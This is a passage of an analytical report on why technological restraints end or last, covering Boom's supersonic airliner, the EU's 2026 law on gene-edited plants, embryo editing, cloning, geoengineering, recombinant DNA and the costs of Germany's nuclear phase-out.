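Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, has become more cautious about the date. "It's not going to happen in '29," he said in an interview released on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). He didn't say whether he meant certification or the first passengers. Yahoo Finance's *United Airlines CEO Sets Boom Overture Odds At 50-50* reports that he had earlier put the odds of the company "flying or not" at 50-50, and that the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia said Overture would never arrive. Kirby's doubts deserve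 more weight than most because his airline placed one of the two largest orders, which gives him reason to promote the aircraft.

### The distance to a passenger service

Supersonic flight has completed only one step of its return, the prototype. Investors have put in enough money for an engine but not an airliner, and much of that money is a bet on data centres.

Changing the American rule will also open only American airspace. Many other countries restrict sonic booms over their land, so an airline flying supersonic from London to Singapore would still need permission from governments along the way.

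Concorde first flew in March 1969 and entered service in January 1976, almost seven years later. Some modern airliners have needed only two years of test flights, but they were ordinary aircraft with engines from experienced manufacturers. If Overture first flew in 2029, when Boom once hoped to be carrying passengers, two to seven years of testing would put its first commercial flight between 2031 and 2036.

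## Gene-edited crops in the European Union

High costs were a much smaller obstacle for gene-edited crops than for Concorde. The main obstacle in the EU was a GMO law written for an older technique, transgenesis, which the law still covers.

### Adding a gene and editing one

Wheat shows the difference between the two techniques. Farmers in Argentina grow a transgenic wheat with a sunflower gene that helps it tolerate drought. Wheat and sunflowers can't cross, so scientists had to insert the gene because breeders couldn't transfer it by pollination.

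Gene editing can start from a gene that wheat already has. Powdery mildew, a fungal disease, infects wheat more easily when a gene called MLO is working. Scientists make a short guide molecule that matches part of this gene and leads a cutting enzyme to it. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses or adds a few letters of DNA, and the gene stops working. The plant then resists mildew without containing anything from another species. (Scientists often do insert foreign DNA to produce the guide and the enzyme, but they can breed it out again afterwards.)

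Barley breeders have used plants with a broken MLO gene for decades, some of them natural variants and others produced by chemical treatment. Wheat is harder because it has three versions of the gene, and all three have to be broken. If one plant in 5,000 had a random mutation that disabled a particular version, a breeder would have to search about 125 billion plants to find one with all three mutations. In practice, the breeder would find the mutations separately and spend years crossing the plants to combine them, whereas gene editing can disable all three versions at once.

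### How the restraint built up

In October 1998 the EU stopped approving new GMOs, although no law required it to. National governments voted on applications, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a type of sweetcorn, for import only. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay.

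By then the five governments had the rules they wanted. The 2001 GMO law (Directive 2001/18) requires developers to assess a product's risks and to monitor its effects after release. Two laws in 2003 tightened the rules on labelling, tracing and approving GMOs in food and animal feed.

Most later approvals were for imports. European farmers still grow only one transgenic crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810, which the EU approved in 1998 before the halt. In 2015 the EU let governments ban farmers from growing an approved GMO for reasons other than safety, such as land use or the effect on other farmers. By October of that year, 19 of the 28 member states had used this opt-out for all or part of their territory.

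The dispute over gene editing reached the EU's Court of Justice through a French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, which objected to herbicide-tolerant crops made by mutagenesis, the deliberate creation of mutations. The EU's directive on genetically modified organisms, Directive 2001/18, exempts some mutagenesis because breeders had used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations since the mid-twentieth century. In July 2018 the court refused to extend that exemption to newer methods (case C-528/16).

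As a result, a wheat plant with thousands of random mutations needed no GMO approval, while one with a single known edit did. This makes little sense if the risk depends only on how the plant's DNA has changed. The court was more concerned with experience, since breeders had used the older methods for decades without apparent harm and gene editing had no such record yet.

### From the court ruling to the 2026 law

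In 2019 the national governments asked the European Commission to study the consequences of the ruling. The Commission concluded in 2021 that the GMO law was unsuitable for many gene-edited plants, partly because it would be hard to enforce. If a plant has the same DNA sequence as a natural or conventionally bred one, a laboratory can't tell whether it was gene-edited, so inspectors would struggle to prove that an unlabelled shipment was illegal.

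The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. Parliament wanted food labels and a ban on patents. The member governments did not agree on a negotiating position until March 2025. In early December 2025, negotiators settled on a text without the food labels or the patent ban.

Foreign ministers adopted the law on behalf of their governments on 21 April 2026. Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Inf'OGM, a French news site critical of GMOs, reports that the 18 states in favour represented 66.59% of the EU's population. They needed 65%, so the margin was about seven million people. Because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, any one of the nine largest countries in favour, including Portugal and Greece, could have stopped the law by abstaining.

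The last stage, in Parliament on 17 June 2026, favoured the law's supporters. Amendments at this stage need a majority of all 720 members, or 361 votes, however many attend. Meunier (2026), in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, counts 663 members present, so opponents needed the votes of 54% of them to amend the law. Some amendments failed narrowly. An election had also changed Parliament since it asked for labels in 2024.

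The EU published the law in its Official Journal on 26 June as Regulation 2026/1388 (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). It entered into force on 16 July. Before the main rules apply in 2028, the European Commission has to specify what evidence developers must submit, and it began asking the public for input in August.

### Which plants count as conventional

The new law puts the gene-edited plants that will count as conventional in category 1. The rest go in category 2, under a somewhat adapted version of the GMO rules. The limits for category 1 are in an annex to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026):

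| Change to the plant's DNA | Limit for category 1 |
|---|---|
| Replacing or inserting letters | 20 letters in each edit |
| Deleting letters | None |
| Adding a continuous stretch of DNA from the breeders' gene pool | No limit on length, but it must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes unless the result already occurs in that pool |
| Moving or reversing a stretch of the plant's own DNA | The same condition |
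| Edits within one protein-coding sequence | Three, not counting added or moved stretches |
| All changes together | 20 for each set of chromosomes |

The breeders' gene pool is all the DNA in a species and in any other species it can be crossed with, including by laboratory methods such as rescuing an embryo that would otherwise die. A protein-coding sequence is the part of a gene that the cell reads to make a protein. The limit of three doesn't apply to edits in the surrounding DNA that controls when the gene is active.

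The limit of 20 changes applies to each set of chromosomes, and many crops have several sets. Meunier calculates that this allows 40 changes in soya, 80 in potatoes and 120 in bread wheat, which has six sets.

A plant can meet all these limits and still fall into category 2 if its developer meant it to tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide. Herbicide-tolerant crops can lead farmers to spray more, and plants that make insecticides may harm pollinators. These exclusions don't fit well with the rest of the law, which treats a plant as conventional if its DNA could have come from conventional breeding. Breeders can also produce herbicide tolerance without gene editing, which may cause the same farming problems.

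Take a hypothetical mildew-resistant wheat. Its developer has disabled the three versions of MLO by deleting five letters from one, 12 from another and 300 from the third. The law allows deletions of any length. Each protein-coding sequence has only one edit, and the total is far below 120 even if the edits count separately on both copies of each chromosome. Resistance to a fungus is not an excluded trait, so the plant belongs in category 1. Further changes could alter the result:

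| Change added to the hypothetical wheat | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A whole resistance gene from a wild grass that wheat can be crossed with | Category 1 | The gene comes from the breeders' gene pool and, in this example, interrupts nothing |
| 25 new letters that don't occur in that pool | Category 2 | The insertion exceeds 20 letters |
| One changed letter that makes the wheat tolerate a herbicide | Category 2 | Herbicide tolerance is an excluded trait |
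| The sunflower gene for drought tolerance | Old GMO law | Wheat and sunflowers cannot be crossed |

### Verification, labels and patents

A developer who wants to test a category 1 plant in European fields must first send its DNA sequence and other evidence to a national authority. The authority has 30 working days to check the evidence and write a report. The Commission and other member states then have 20 days to object. If nobody does, the authority decides within another ten working days, for a total of about 11 weeks. If someone objects, the Commission must consult the European Food Safety Authority and draft a decision, which extends the process to about 18 weeks.

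For a plant that has had no field trials in the EU, the developer applies to the food safety authority before selling it. The authority and the Commission each have 30 working days, or about 12 weeks in total. For a category 2 plant, the authority normally has six months just to give its safety opinion, or four if the plant has a useful trait such as disease resistance and is not herbicide-tolerant.

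Officials have to check the evidence before a plant gets category 1 status, so Meunier's claim that a company can get this status just by declaring it is too strong. But the officials check only whether the plant meets the criteria, not whether it is safe. Once they have approved it, breeders can cross it with other approved or conventional plants and sell the offspring without another check.

Category 1 seed must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number, and the Commission will list each plant in a public database. Bread or flour made from these plants needs no label.

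Organic farmers are not allowed to use either category. If a little category 1 material gets into an organic crop by accident or in a way that nobody could reasonably avoid, the farmer can still sell the crop as organic. This protects farmers from losing their certification because of what a neighbour grows, but it won't satisfy customers who want to avoid gene-edited food entirely.

Companies can still patent gene-edited plants. Applicants for category 1 status must declare the patents they know about, and those who hold patents must state whether they are willing to license them on fair terms. Officials will not check these statements. The Commission must oversee a voluntary code of conduct by January 2028, set up an expert group and assess the effect of patents a year after the first products go on sale. It could then propose stronger rules.

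### The arguments over the law

Supporters mainly argue that if two plants have the same DNA, the method that produced them can't make one more dangerous than the other. Austria replied in the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) that nobody had given a scientific reason for the limits in the annex. But the European Food Safety Authority had defended the Commission's original criteria in 2024, noting that natural and random mutation produce the same kinds and numbers of changes. Austria's complaint is stronger against the final text, because negotiators exempted some of the DNA around genes from the limit on edits.

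Hungary objected that the law sorts plants by the size and number of their edits and ignores what the edits do. This is a fair criticism of the limits as a measure of risk, because changing one DNA letter can matter more than a long deletion. But regulators don't assess the effects of mutations in most conventionally bred plants either, and an unusual mutation can be just as harmful in them. If an edit greatly changes a food's nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances, the EU's separate law on novel foods still requires a safety assessment. Governments can also take emergency measures against a dangerous category 1 plant, but only after they notice the danger.

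The mildew-resistant wheat shows that the two sides disagree about speed. Conventional breeders could produce it, but much more slowly. Supporters see the speed as the main benefit. Opponents can reply that breeders' long record of safety comes from a slower process, in which they grow and discard many plants before selling one. Slovenia also warned about unintended changes, which a developer may miss when looking only for the intended edits. Random mutagenesis causes many more such changes, so Slovenia's warning is a better argument for testing all new varieties than for singling out gene editing.

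Farm organisations want crops that need less pesticide and cope better with a changing climate. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, called the law a "landmark decision" in Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Critics call these benefits speculative, and a plant that resists mildew in a greenhouse may indeed not do so in the field. But the law only has to let farmers try such plants, because farmers can stop buying the ones that don't work.

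The opponents' case is stronger on labels. Friends of the Earth Europe's *EU lawmakers abolish minimum rights for consumers, breeders, food sector* (2026) objects that the law ends safety checks, tracing and labelling for the new plants. Seed labels weaken this objection, because a miller who wants wheat without gene editing can contract with farmers who buy other seed. But those who avoid the technology will have to pay for keeping the two harvests apart. Austria asked how organic farmers could keep the two apart without labels on animal feed. Supporters could answer that a compulsory food label would be hard to enforce when a laboratory can't detect the difference. The EU could still require records from the seed onwards, as it already does for transgenic crops, but farmers and food companies that don't mind gene editing would then bear much of the cost.

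Croatia and Hungary wanted governments to be able to ban the growing of all gene-edited plants, as they can with other GMOs, but the law allows this only for category 2. If category 1 plants are equivalent to conventional ones, a ban would be an ordinary trade barrier within the EU's single market. That argument addresses concerns about safety, but not the objection of governments whose voters don't want these crops nearby. In 2015, the EU accepted that objection as grounds for national bans on growing transgenic crops.

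Supporters of gene editing disagree about patents. A category 1 plant is exempt from the GMO rules because it is close enough to a conventional plant, but its developer can still patent it, unlike a plant bred only by crossing and selection. Small breeders fear that they will have to pay large companies for traits or stop using them. The European Parliament and Council of the EU state in the regulation's preamble that such a patent must exclude plants with the same trait that come from conventional breeding. Breeders may find that protection hard to use, because if they are accused of copying, they could have to prove where a trait came from when a DNA test can't settle it.

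### Two lawsuits against the regulation

In September 2026 the EU's courts published two challenges to the regulation, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia, which had voted against the law, brought one before the Court of Justice. A German organic breeding association, Dottenfelder Bio-Saat, and others brought the second before the lower General Court.

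The German group disputes the claim of equivalence and argues that the law breaches the precautionary principle, under which regulators should act against a serious risk before it is proven. It also says that contamination and the cost of preventing it will violate the economic rights of farmers and food companies that avoid GMOs. Its lawyer, Gerd Winter, concedes in GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* that the group may struggle to have the case heard. Private parties usually have to show that an EU law affects them individually, which is difficult when the law applies to everyone.

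Slovakia doesn't have this problem, because a member state can challenge any EU law. Neither case suspends the regulation, so preparations can continue while the judges decide. A partial annulment might still give opponents some of what they want, but a full annulment would put category 1 plants back under the rules that the 2018 ruling applied to them.

### England's looser law

England started to relax its rules before the EU did. A 2023 act created a category of "precision-bred" organisms, whose genetic changes could have come from traditional breeding. The regulations that let companies sell such plants took effect in late 2025. They don't apply in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland (Portas, 2026, *Meet your new gene edited food*). England sets no fixed limit of 20 edits, doesn't exclude herbicide tolerance, and decided against compulsory labelling and tracing.

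The campaign group Beyond GM, two organic farmers and a consumer sued over that last decision. The government lost on 4 June 2026 because officials had wrongly advised the farming minister about his powers to require labelling and tracing. The High Court objected to how he had reached the decision but did not rule that gene-edited food must have labels.

Nineteen days later, a new minister who had been in office for 11 days decided to keep the policy, according to GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid*. The campaigners have also challenged that decision. *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported that the High Court was due to consider in November what should happen to the original regulations.

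A trade deal could also limit England's freedom to set its own rules. Clarke (2026), in *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk*, reports that the British government is negotiating closer alignment with EU food and plant health law and wants an exception for gene-edited crops. Without that exception, England might have to bring back the stricter rules it has just dropped, at least until the EU's new law applies in July 2028.

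### The restraint that the EU kept

The EU still restricts transgenic crops. MON 810 maize would fail the new test both because it contains a bacterial gene and because it makes an insecticide. The drought-tolerant wheat with a sunflower gene would also stay under the old law, even if it proved more useful than any gene-edited wheat. Lawmakers give two reasons in the regulation's preamble: genes from species that can't be crossed with the plant may carry specific risks, and they saw no sign that the existing rules for transgenic crops needed changing.

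Keeping those rules also made it easier to vote for the reform, because politicians could support it without telling voters that they had been wrong about transgenic crops. Silvia Sardone, speaking for the right-wing Patriots group in Parliament, said that its members still opposed GMOs but considered the new techniques "entirely different", Meunier reports. The regulation, however, still defines gene-edited plants as GMOs and then exempts some of them.

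Whether Europe shows that restraint only postpones a technology therefore depends on the technology. For gene-edited plants in category 1, the delay will have lasted ten years from the court ruling if the new rules apply on time. For growing transgenic crops, restraint has lasted since 1998, apart from MON 810 and a few short-lived exceptions, and the EU has set no date for ending it. But Europe imports large amounts of transgenic soya and maize for animal feed, and it has long accepted insulin made by microbes with a human gene, which Regnault-Roger and colleagues give as a familiar use of transgenesis.

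The two sets of rules will probably influence what companies develop. A company that wants to sell drought-tolerant wheat to European farmers now has good reason to look for a solution in wheat's own genes, even if a sunflower gene works better. If it succeeds, farmers will get a trait they could not get under the old rules, but the technique the EU originally restrained will remain largely unused there.

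## Why some restraints end and others last

This report starts from three technologies that are coming back, so its cases include only restraints that weakened. To judge whether restraints usually delay a technology rather than stop it, we also need to look at restraints that have lasted.

### The selection problem

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has the opposite bias. It looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. By 2023 its researchers had investigated nuclear power, solar geoengineering and challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts dates all three restraints "to Present", although nuclear power is also among the revivals. Someone who counted only these cases would conclude that no restraint ends, the opposite of what the revivals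 alone would suggest.

A fairer test would be to list every restraint that governments or scientists adopted in a given period and track what happened to each one. Many would be hard to find, because historians rarely write about technologies that nobody built, as Maas warned in Verfassungsblog.

Even a complete list of restraints would include some that are still in force but may yet end. Suppose every restraint has a 2% chance of ending each year, so that all of them eventually end. After 30 years, 55% (0.98^30) would still be in force. Now suppose instead that half of all restraints are permanent and the rest have a 10% chance of ending each year. After 30 years, 52% would still be in force, so an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart. After a century, however, 13% would remain in the first case and 50% in the second. Few restraints on modern technologies are old enough for us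 to tell which case we are in.

### Four other restraints

| Restraint | Start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | National bans, mostly from 1997 | In force in many countries; no confirmed birth |
| Editing human embryos for birth | Bans from the 1990s; US funding rule from 2015 | In force; three known births in China; start-ups preparing |
| Solar geoengineering | Publishing taboo until 2006, then blocked experiments | Research funding growing; no large-scale use |
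| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary halt in July 1974 | Ended in February 1975; routine since |

In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Peru banned human cloning in 1997 and Switzerland in 1998, according to *Variations and voids*, a survey of national laws, and Britain banned cloning to produce a child in 2001. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning, according to *UN bans reproductive cloning* (The Scientist). *State Laws on Human Cloning* (The New Atlantis, 2015) found no US federal law on the subject beyond limits on funding. But the Food and Drug Administration had claimed the power to refuse permission and said it would use it, according to *Cloning Policy in the United States* (The New Atlantis).

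Greely (2020), in *'A real mystery'*, asks why nobody has announced an attempt to make a cloned baby. Scientists had cloned human embryos by 2013, and many countries have never banned the practice, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Cloning remains inefficient and expensive, according to Dushyanthen (2026), in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*. Companies can tolerate that with animals, which they now clone commercially, as SRF's *Klonen ist 30 Jahre nach Dolly alltäglich* reports, but failed pregnancies and sick children would be much harder to accept. Few people have much use for a cloned child, so the restraint has faced little pressure in the almost 30 years it has lasted.

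There is more pressure to edit embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed a third edited baby, and He Jiankui spent three years in prison and paid a three-million-yuan fine, according to Scientific American. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty, bans heritable editing in the 29 countries that have ratified it, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). A wider count in Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) found 75 countries that prohibit heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly permits it.

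Several start-ups now want to change this. NPR (2025) reported that in August 2025 Cathy Tie became the first to announce a company that would try to create gene-edited babies. The company closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and Tie launched another, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethical oversight. It aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). A competitor, Preventive, has considered experimenting abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

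Three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies responded by asking for a longer wait. They proposed a global halt to heritable genome editing in Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) and repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). In South Africa, where policy is less settled, the research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after objections, and a national consultation began in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

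Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with fine particles that aircraft release into the stratosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and could bring $1–10 trillion a year in benefits by mid-century. Scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering before 2006 because the subject was taboo. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, argued that they should study it, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year.

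Opponents of geoengineering turned to stopping experiments. In 2011 a British research council postponed a plan to spray a little water through a one-kilometre hose held up by a balloon, and the team cancelled it the next year. A city council in California shut down a test of a machine that makes sea-salt mist, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024).

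Research on reflecting sunlight is now attracting money. A British government agency announced £56.8 million for 21 projects in May 2025, according to O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million and hopes to sell reflective particles to governments. Young (2026) reports the funding and critics' warnings in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*. Nobody yet knows whether the technique could be used responsibly, but Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, lists 45 research activities that would help to find out. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, writes that as of 3 December 2026 the world had not decided whether to use it.

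The halt on recombinant DNA was much shorter. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other scientists to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as putting genes from cancer viruses into bacteria. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the work continued without apparent harm. By 1982 the FDA had approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

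The scientists who called this halt also wanted to do the experiments, so they had good reason to agree quickly on how to end it. Most opponents of geoengineering and embryo editing don't want the technology at all, and many would see no loss in a permanent halt.

### Who stops a technology, and how

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa compares nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials. He thinks social norms are strongest when enforceable rules support them. If a drug company had defied the FDA and infected volunteers with covid, for example, it would have lost its standing in medicine as well as its chance of approval.

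Scientists have the most influence early on, when politicians and the public depend on them to judge what is reasonable. They also work across borders, which may explain why the restraint on geoengineering is close to global while nuclear policy differs from country to country. Later, small groups of campaigners can block individual projects and build a national movement from those victories, as they did with reactors in California and West Germany. But campaigners need some way to influence the decision. France announced its large nuclear programme without a public or parliamentary debate, and AI Impacts reports that protests there were much less successful. By 2023 France got about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

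Regulators also have a reason to be cautious. People blame them if they approve something that goes wrong, but give them little credit when it goes well and rarely notice a good product they turned down. Korzekwa thinks this helps explain the slow use of challenge trials. These trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers did not run the first covid challenge trial until several vaccines had passed ordinary tests.

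Restraint can also prolong itself. The cost of a technology often falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If that fraction is 20%, the cost falls to 41% of its starting level after four doublings and 11% after ten. If production stops after four, the cost stays at 41%, and later buyers reject the technology as too expensive. Korzekwa thinks this happened to nuclear power, though Koomey and colleagues dismissed the early fall in American reactor costs as irrelevant to modern plants. Geoengineering is a clearer example, because opponents argue that nobody has shown it to be safe and also block even small experiments that could help show whether it is.

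Korzekwa's own main doubt about these cases is that we don't know who was tempted to use the technologies. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits millions of people a little, but no company can charge them for it. A restraint that lasts even though the public forgoes a trillion dollars of benefits may therefore have faced much less pressure from anyone able to act. This matters for predicting which technologies will return, because a technology can become more tempting without becoming more valuable overall if one buyer can capture more of the value.

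### Rivalry between states

Rivalry between countries explains little about why the three technologies returned. The Soviet Union first flew its supersonic airliner in December 1968 and Concorde first flew in March 1969, yet Congress cancelled the American programme two years later. The trade complaint over Europe's halt on GMO approvals did little to get transgenic crops onto farms there.

Pressure from rival countries helps explain the return of nuclear power. American politicians want to catch up with China's reactor programme, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made imported energy look risky. But Germany closed its last reactors 14 months after the invasion, although it had more reason than almost any other country to keep them.

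Geoengineering should be a good test of restraint. AI Impacts thinks a single large country could afford it and might gain on the order of $10 billion a year, but none has tried. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) found that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate, so even the fear that a lone actor might try seems exaggerated.

None of these technologies would have let one country dominate another, so they can't show what happens to restraint when rivals believe dominance is at stake.

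### Changes in public opinion

American support for nuclear power has recovered to about its 2010 level. The polling company Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. The support in 2010 did not produce a revival, and owners later closed 13 reactors. Pew Research Center, which asks about building more plants, found that support rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. Data centres began to need more power over the same period, so public opinion may have made the restarts easier without causing them.

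Elsewhere, governments have often gone against the majority in polls or referendums. A poll for the German broadcaster ARD in April 2023 found that 59% of Germans thought it was wrong to finish the phase-out, but the reactors closed that month. Taiwan's reactor stayed shut although most of those who voted in the 2025 referendum wanted a restart. Italy's Senate approved a return to nuclear power, which voters had twice rejected.

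The EU law probably passed because few voters were paying attention to gene editing, not because they had been won over. Europeans may also have become less worried about modified food. In a 2010 EU survey, 66% said they were worried about GMOs in food. In 2019, when another EU survey asked people to pick their main concerns about food, 27% chose genetically modified ingredients and only 4% chose genome editing. The questions were too different to measure any fall in worry, and many people had never heard of genome editing. Pew's 2020 results from 20 countries, in Europe and elsewhere, still showed widespread doubt. In the typical country, 48% thought genetically modified food was unsafe to eat and 13% thought it was safe.

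The best evidence on whether Americans will accept the noise of supersonic flight is still the 1964 test in Oklahoma City, so the FAA proposed lifting the ban without evidence that people had become more tolerant.

Poll results on embryo editing depend heavily on the question, so a start-up and its opponents could both quote the same survey accurately. In one Pew survey, majorities in all 20 countries favoured editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but in 16 of those countries a majority also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, according to Undark.

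### Rules that were easy to reverse

The restraints that were easiest to reverse were not always the first to end. The FAA could have replaced the American supersonic ban at any time without asking Congress, but the ban has lasted 53 years. The EU's GMO law was much harder to change because that required a proposal from the Commission, a vote in Parliament and a weighted majority of governments. Yet the EU exempted many gene-edited plants within eight years of the court ruling that had placed them under the law.

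The American rule against gene-edited babies is even weaker on paper. It is a rider of about 100 words in the annual spending bill, so Congress has to renew it every year. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos. If Congress had a 25% chance of dropping the rider each year, it would have had only a 6% chance of surviving ten renewals. A House subcommittee left it out of a draft in 2019, but the full committee soon put it back. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line" and bought time for discussion.

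These rules lasted because nobody with enough influence stood to gain much from removing them, and any politician who removed them could expect blame if something went wrong. The voluntary halt on recombinant-DNA research ended after seven months because the researchers bound by it wanted to get back to work.

Physical reversibility matters more, as the contrast between Japan's maintained reactors and Germany's half-dismantled ones suggests.

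### A jump in demand

The American reactor restarts are the best example of demand ending a restraint, although those plants had closed more because of cost than because of any rule. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes Silicon Valley firms as the newest advocates of a nuclear revival. This fits Korzekwa's point about who benefits, since technology companies can capture enough of a working reactor's value to pay for it and have the money to lobby for it.

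Demand explains the return of supersonic flight and gene-edited crops less well. Demand for supersonic tickets did not surge before the FAA's proposal, and European farmers' interest in hardier crops grew gradually. Even in nuclear power, Japan began restarting its reactors in 2015, long before the recent growth in data centres.

A sudden need seems to revive a technology when a company can buy it, but to do much less when officials have to approve something they consider unethical or have already promised to end. Few products have ever been in such demand as a Covid vaccine was in 2020, but ethics boards and regulators did not let challenge trials speed up its approval. Germany's gas shortage in 2022 kept its last reactors open for only three and a half extra months.

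Medical demand for embryo editing is tiny. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually create several embryos by IVF and choose a healthy one. Editing would help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, but researchers quoted by Undark in 2019 estimated that such couples probably have fewer than a dozen babies a year in the United States. The start-ups would need to expand into other uses to find many customers. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry told investors and scientists that enhancement was the only real purpose of editing embryos, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Enhancement could create much more demand, but it would also strengthen the main ethical objection.

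### A new version that meets the old objection

The most common reason a restraint ended was that a new version of the technology avoided the original objection. Recombinant-DNA research resumed once scientists had agreed to use containment and weakened bacteria. The EU exempted plants that contain no genes from unrelated species, and the FAA's proposal depends on supersonic flights that keep the boom from reaching the ground. In each case, officials or scientists could allow the new version without admitting that they had been wrong about the old one.

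Improvements in the technology don't explain the nuclear restarts, since Palisades will have much the same reactor it had in 2022. An improved version can also go without permission for a long time, as aircraft shaped to soften the sonic boom have since 2003. So a new version helps make a return possible, but somebody still has to want that return enough to get the rules changed.

The restraints on sonic booms and transgenic crops have lasted, but engineers and breeders have found ways around them. Describing these cases as a return after a delay is therefore partly misleading, because people later allowed a somewhat different technology from the one they had postponed.

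On this evidence, embryo editing is more likely to return than cloning, because scientists are working on its safety problems and investors are funding the work. In 2026 researchers reported correcting disease-causing variants in human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. They still called medical use premature, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. One remaining problem is that editing may work in some of an embryo's cells and fail in others, and doctors can safely test only a few. If editing had failed in a fifth of the cells, a test of five random cells would find no faulty ones 33% of the time.

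Some bioethicists are already trying to answer the objection that edited genes would pass to later generations. Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new ways to make edits reversible weaken the case for a ban, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework* (2026). Reversibility might satisfy people whose main worry is a permanent mistake, but no improvement in the technique is likely to persuade those who think parents should not choose their children's traits at all.

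## What the delays cost and what they achieved

Researchers have to estimate the losses from a delay by modeling a world in which nobody held the technology back, and their results depend heavily on what they assume people would have done in that world. For nuclear power, several comparisons suggest that closing working reactors led to many deaths. The estimates for crops are less certain, and those for supersonic flight concern a fleet that airlines might never have bought.

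### Germany's phase-out

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten reactors that Germany closed between 2011 and 2017. These closures make a good test because politics caused them, not a change in running costs. The economists trained a machine-learning model on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and the hourly output of power plants, then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures.

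On their estimate, the phase-out cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Power stations burning hard coal made up more than half of that, and imports and gas made up most of the rest. Carbon dioxide emissions were 36 million tonnes a year higher than they would have been, and the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Valuing each life at $7.9 million and each tonne of carbon dioxide at $50, Jarvis and colleagues arrived at these yearly costs:

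| Effect of the phase-out | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating and import costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less waste | −0.2 |
| Total (parts rounded) | 12.2 |

The total depends mostly on how the deaths are counted and valued. If each life is valued at $3 million, it falls to $6.4 billion. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from air monitors near the power stations instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths halved to $4.3 billion. The better figure to use is the range of €3–8 billion a year from the later journal version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022). *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) notes that the study counts only deaths inside Germany, although smoke also drifts across borders.

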